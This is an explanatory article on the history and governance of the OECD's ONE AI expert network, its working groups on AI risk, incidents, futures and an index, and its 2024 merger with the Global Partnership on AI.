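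It also gave governments more control. The working party discussed versions of the paper on defining AI incidents at five meetings between November 2022 and February 2024, before the committee approved it. Delegates could also shape the experts' plans. When the AI Futures group first met in 2023, the Secretariat presented a proposed vision that it had developed from the working party's feedback.

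The change disadvantaged invited experts like Muller. Under the old arrangement, she could sit in the national policies group because the OECD had asked her to. In the working party, anyone from outside government had to join through one of the four stakeholder groups.

### Why the work turned to risk and incidents

In March 2022, Wyckoff (2022) listed three groups under the working party in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*: Classification & Risk, Tools & Accountability, and the compute task force. By December there were four, which Perset (2022) listed in *OECD & Trustworthy AI* as risk and accountability, incident reporting, compute and climate, and foresight. JIPDEC (2023), a Japanese digital policy institute, still described the three earlier groups in January 2023.

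The plans for this shift predated ChatGPT. The classification report proposed an incident tracker and a method for assessing risk in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. The experts could now describe a system and wanted to judge how much harm it might do, preferably with evidence from cases where something had gone wrong.

A second cause was that governments and standards bodies were developing separate approaches to AI risk. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act with four levels of risk, while NIST and several international standards bodies were working on their own approaches. A company selling the same product in Europe, Japan and the United States could face three sets of checks that used different terms for similar things. The OECD wanted to make the rules compatible before they took effect, and Perset told a Brussels audience that the time to do so "is now".

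Nozha Boujemaa of IKEA, Sebastian Hallensleben of the German engineering association VDE, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies co-chaired the Risk & Accountability group. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability*, the group planned to start by mapping existing standards onto a common set of steps, then compare the terms, turn the results into good practice for companies, study certification schemes and build an online comparison tool. The steps were to define the system and its context, assess the risks, treat them and govern the whole process. *Common Guideposts to Promote Interoperability in AI Risk Management*, which the OECD published in 2023, closely matches the first part of that plan.

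Hallensleben had also co-chaired the classification group, and the new group built on earlier OECD work on accountability. The new group therefore looks like a merger of the classification and tools groups, though the OECD does not seem to have described it as one.

### Defining an AI incident

The origins of the incidents group are clearer. According to *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), members of the former classification group discussed the first drafts in workshops between July and October 2022. The OECD made the incidents group official in January 2023. In October 2023 it published a review of how other fields define incidents, which covered more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Its paper on definitions followed in May 2024.

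Under these definitions, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human or other protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, it is an incident if a bank's credit-scoring system unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, but a hazard if the bank finds the fault in testing and fixes it before anyone applies.

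The most severe category is an AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The definition of a serious incident follows the one then proposed for the EU's AI Act, so here the OECD's experts were partly adopting European vocabulary rather than supplying it. Irina Orssich of the European Commission co-chaired the group.

The OECD also began tracking incidents through news reports, and its AI Incidents Monitor entered its first phase in 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents* cites an "exponential increase" in incidents as a reason for the work. The trend is plausible, since far more people were using AI, but a count of news stories also rises when journalists take more interest in a subject. Perset herself had warned of "significant sampling bias" in the early data.

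### AI futures, privacy and the index

The AI Futures group first met on 13 July 2023, with 54 experts from at least 21 countries. Its co-chairs were the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of Germany's labour ministry. Perset had listed a group on "AI foresight" seven months earlier, which was probably the same project under another name.

Its members held a wider range of views than those of most OECD groups. Yoshua Bengio and Toby Ord, who have both warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, served alongside Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which focuses on the power of technology companies. According to the OECD (2023), members disagreed about open-source models, which some valued as a check on proprietary control and others thought too easy to misuse. They also disagreed about whether human-level AI was likely and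 how much attention it deserved compared with present harms.

They did agree that the group should record its disagreements rather than force a consensus. That was sensible, because a text that all 54 could accept would probably have given governments very little information. They planned to review possible risks and benefits, choose the most important and develop scenarios for them, but their main report did not come out until November 2024.

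Much less is on record about the two remaining groups. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* mentions an expert group on data and privacy, and *AI, Data Governance and Privacy*, which the OECD published in June 2024, covers the same subject. The terms of reference from that summer allow AIGO's secretariat to run a group jointly with another OECD body, which would suit a topic shared with privacy regulators. The AI index group worked on a way to compare countries' progress, but its index appeared only after the merger with the Global Partnership on AI.

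## The merger with the Global Partnership on AI from 2024

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020, four months after ONE AI first met. GPAI also brought governments and experts together around the OECD AI Principles, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. The two networks worked side by side for four years before governments decided to merge them.

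### A second network of experts

Canada first proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. France took up the plan, and the two countries announced it in 2019. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the United States stayed out at first, then joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the name changed to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The administration also supported putting the secretariat at the OECD, to keep GPAI close to the OECD's own work on AI.

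GPAI's experts formed a Multistakeholder Experts Group with four working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris, and later one in Tokyo, supported the experts with money from their own governments. The secretariat at the OECD served the member governments and had to keep out of the substance of the experts' work.

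GPAI's experts had more freedom than ONE AI's. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), they took part as individuals for three-year terms and could nominate themselves without a government's backing. They elected their own chairs and held six of the 12 seats on the committee that drew up the annual work plan. Governments appointed the experts, approved their projects and could comment on drafts. But the experts who led a project approved the final report, and a disclaimer stated whose views it represented.

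GPAI was supposed to concentrate on putting AI to use and leave high-level policy to others. To avoid duplication, its rules also invited the OECD into every working group. The two networks still covered very similar subjects. GPAI had a group on data governance while ONE AI had one on data and privacy, and a specialist in responsible AI could have fitted into either network.

### Why GPAI could not carry on as it was

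Brookings traces much of GPAI's trouble to its centres in Montreal and Paris. They organised all the substantive work, so other members felt that the partnership belonged to its two founders. Governments also found it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and the resulting uncertainty over funding led to frequent staff changes.

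The experts and the governments also disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy should be left to officials with formal mandates, and that GPAI should provide practical tools. Brookings says this frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs. Meanwhile the OECD, with technical input from ONE AI, "filled the vacuum" with practical work such as the classification framework and the tracking of incidents.

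The immediate cause of the merger was an expiring agreement with Canada and France, under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat. The agreement was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent part of that year trying to negotiate a new one but failed, so they extended the old one by six months, to 30 June 2024. A working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024 to find a lasting solution.

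On 7 March, the working group presented two options to GPAI's Executive Council, where officials from every member sat. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint partnership at the same meeting.

A concept note from GPAI (2024) made a largely practical case for the merger. One secretariat would replace two overlapping ones. The OECD's financial rules would apply, so members would not need another agreement of the kind they had just failed to reach. Countries outside the OECD would pay €20,000 a year instead of €54,000, and OECD members would contribute through the organisation's core budget. GPAI's secretariat, which wrote the note, was housed at the OECD and so was hardly neutral. But the savings were real, and a move would have meant finding another host in under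 four months.

The members' conditions were to keep GPAI's identity and brand, include more countries and make it easier to work with experts. One member asked for clearer wording on the equal standing of countries outside the OECD and on control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June. Ministers had until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement ran out, to comment, and silence counted as approval.

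GPAI ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July 2024 in a meeting chaired by India's Jitin Prasada, according to the Press Information Bureau's *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (2024). In the New Delhi declaration, GPAI (2024) announced an "integrated partnership" with the OECD and committed to merging ONE AI and GPAI's experts into "a single expert community". In 2023, the ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

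The new partnership had 44 member countries, according to the OECD (2024). Six of them were not OECD members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

### The design of the new partnership

The Plenary is the partnership's main working body. Officials from all members meet there at least twice a year to agree the work programme and budget, admit new members and approve reports. Ministers meet in the Council, normally once a year, to give general direction. Between Plenaries, a Steering Group of interested members prepares proposals but makes no decisions.

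The OECD side started with the stronger position in the Steering Group. The concept note gave 15 countries and the European Union seats for the rest of 2024. All but India and Serbia were already on the bureau, or leadership, of the AIGO working party.

The experts were to form one informal community, overseen by all the members and co-ordinated by the Secretariat. Six groups came from ONE AI: data and privacy, the AI index, risk and accountability, AI futures, incidents, and compute and climate. They would join GPAI's four. The rules for the combined community differed from those of both earlier networks:

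| | ONE AI | GPAI before the merger | Expert community as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes experts | Governments and stakeholder groups; others by invitation | Governments, or experts themselves | Governments; others by the Secretariat's invitation |
| Length of term | One year, renewable | Three years, renewable | No limit |
| Who chooses co-chairs | The Secretariat, after consultation | The experts in the group | Not specified |
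| Experts' role in governing bodies | Co-chairs attend committee meetings as appropriate | Half the seats on the Steering Committee, with votes | Co-chairs join the Steering Group and observe the Plenary |
| Who approves reports | The digital policy committee, through the AIGO working party | The experts leading the project | The Plenary |

Most of these changes favoured ONE AI's members. They would no longer need to renew their places every year, and their co-chairs gained a regular seat where governments planned the work. However, unlimited terms remove a yearly check on whether members attend.

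Unions, business and civil society may no longer be able to appoint their own experts, as each of the four stakeholder groups could in ONE AI. The concept note gives them seats in the Steering Group and the Plenary, but it mentions only nominations by members and invitations by the Secretariat. A union that wanted a labour economist in the group on the future of work would apparently have to persuade a government to nominate one or the Secretariat to invite one.

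### One report from outline to publication

Suppose the work programme includes a report on how small farms use AI. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group, where the experts' co-chairs can comment alongside governments, unions and businesses. The Plenary then comments on the revised outline.

The Secretariat writes the full report, again in consultation with the experts, and sends it to delegates three weeks before the Plenary. If the delegates reach consensus, they approve and declassify the report, and the OECD publishes it with both the GPAI and OECD logos. Because the Plenary meets twice a year, delegates could easily consider the outline and the final text six months apart, unless they deal with one of them in writing between meetings.

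The experts contribute twice but do not approve the result, which a single government can delay. ONE AI's members were used to this, but GPAI's experts had previously approved their own reports and so lost much more authority in the merger.

### What happened to the experts' independence

The merger also allows experts to run projects outside the official work programme under a separate "affiliated" brand. Its logo resembles GPAI's but marks the work as the experts' own. The experts must first tell the members, who have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The concept note does not explain what happens if a government objects.

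The affiliated brand gives experts some freedom, but the partnership does not fund projects that use it. In practice, these projects depend on outside money or on the centres, which Canada, France and Japan fund. An expert who wanted to publish something unwelcome to those governments could have trouble finding support.

Brookings defends the merger on different grounds, arguing that busy experts need to know what effect they will have and that GPAI's experts would now have a direct channel into the OECD's policy recommendations. This answers their earlier frustration well. It does less to settle the question of independence, because a report that needs the consent of 44 governments is unlikely to criticise any of them sharply. Still, the experts' earlier independence had limited value if, as Brookings says, they produced little that anyone could use.

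### From the first Plenary to the 2026 work plan

The Plenary first met in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024. ONE AI's AI Futures group, still chaired by Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, also met there. Daniel Faggella, an analyst who took part, describes the discussion in Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024). Some participants worried that humans could lose control of advanced AI, but most were reluctant to make this a near-term priority. They broadly agreed that it was useful to work through scenarios, as the group had planned to do since 2023.

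The Council held its first meeting in Belgrade on 4 December. In the Belgrade declaration, GPAI (2024) confirmed that the partnership's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". At the meeting, a participant suggested mentioning UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which GPAI's ministers had endorsed in New Delhi five months earlier. The chair left it out because the members did not fully agree, according to the summary record from GPAI (2025).

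The Secretariat was supposed to look for gaps and duplication among the ten groups. In 2025, the OECD's community page listed all ten groups' subjects, along with generative AI and health. "Data governance" and "data and privacy" were still separate entries. The list shows little sign of consolidation, though it does not prove that every group was meeting.

Slovakia told other EU governments that it planned to host the next Council in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November 2025, where ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" (Council of the EU, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes three events at the AI forum held in Bratislava that week, none of them a GPAI Council. The Council seems to have met instead on 20 February 2026, when ministers gathered in New Delhi.

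There, ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members and praised the success of the integrated partnership, according to GPAI (2026). Their praise carries limited weight because they were judging their own creation. Their priorities for the partnership were more informative and included live data on countries' computing capacity, which ONE AI's compute task force had wanted to collect in 2021, and more entries for the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. They also wanted further analysis of AI agents and a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership.

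By July 2026, the expert community had over 500 members, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists "240+ experts" alongside the partnership's original total of 44 countries. The lower number may be out of date, or it may cover only the experts who work with the centres.

Under the 2026 work plan, the centres are supporting nine "GPAI Associated Projects", which appears to be the final form of the affiliated brand. One project pairs teams building responsible AI systems with experienced mentors. Another brings data holders and AI developers together to find lawful ways of sharing training data, and a third connects laboratories that study AI at work. The student projects began in GPAI's future of work group in 2021, so some of that group's work has survived the merger. The projects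 are useful, but none seems likely to embarrass a government, so they don't show how much independence the experts have kept.

### The AI index

The OECD.AI Index, published in 2026, is the most substantial product of a ONE AI group since the merger. It combines 28 indicators to measure how far countries are carrying out the five recommendations to governments in the OECD AI Principles. The OECD does not intend it as a ranking.

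On its page for the OECD.AI Index, the OECD credits the index's expert group, which met eight times over two years. Its members included "ONE.AI experts", delegates from the AIGO working party, and specialists from Stanford and the European Commission's research centre. The group also included people from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which helped fund the index.

The Secretariat presented the work to the AIGO working party five times. The OECD's technical paper (2026) has an AIGO document number, and its foreword mentions discussions in the working party and the digital policy committee but not in the GPAI Plenary. At least one of ONE AI's groups therefore seems to have finished its work through the channels used before the merger.

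According to an earlier OECD page, the group planned for the index to inform the 2024 review of the Principles and to cover as many countries as possible. The index came too late for the review and covers only OECD members, so it leaves out India and Brazil, which have equal standing in GPAI. The OECD hopes to add GPAI's other members when it has comparable data.

### Does ONE AI still exist?

The OECD has continued to use the name ONE AI. It issued the network's terms of reference on 17 July 2024, two weeks after the New Delhi declaration. The terms do not mention the merger, and they keep the one-year appointments that the concept note had dropped. The OECD still offered the document for download in March 2026, and in July 2026 an OECD page still described the network as an informal adviser to the AIGO working party.

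Other pages suggest that the merger had begun but not finished. In November 2025, the incidents group's page on the OECD site still had a notice that ONE AI and GPAI's experts "are forming a new expert community". Either the process had taken at least 16 months or the page was out of date.

The latest wording comes from the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance*, an invitation to an event in Paris on 8 December 2026. The event is open to GPAI delegates and the "OECD-GPAI Expert Community", and the invitation does not mention ONE AI. One speaker, Clara Neppel of the IEEE, joined ONE AI in 2020.

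The OECD now appears to treat the experts as one community, and ONE AI probably remains mainly as a name for the part that came from the OECD. Ministers committed to the merger in July 2024, but neither their declaration nor the concept note gave a date for closing ONE AI. The network's mandate came from the digital policy committee, and the OECD does not appear to have announced a decision to end it.
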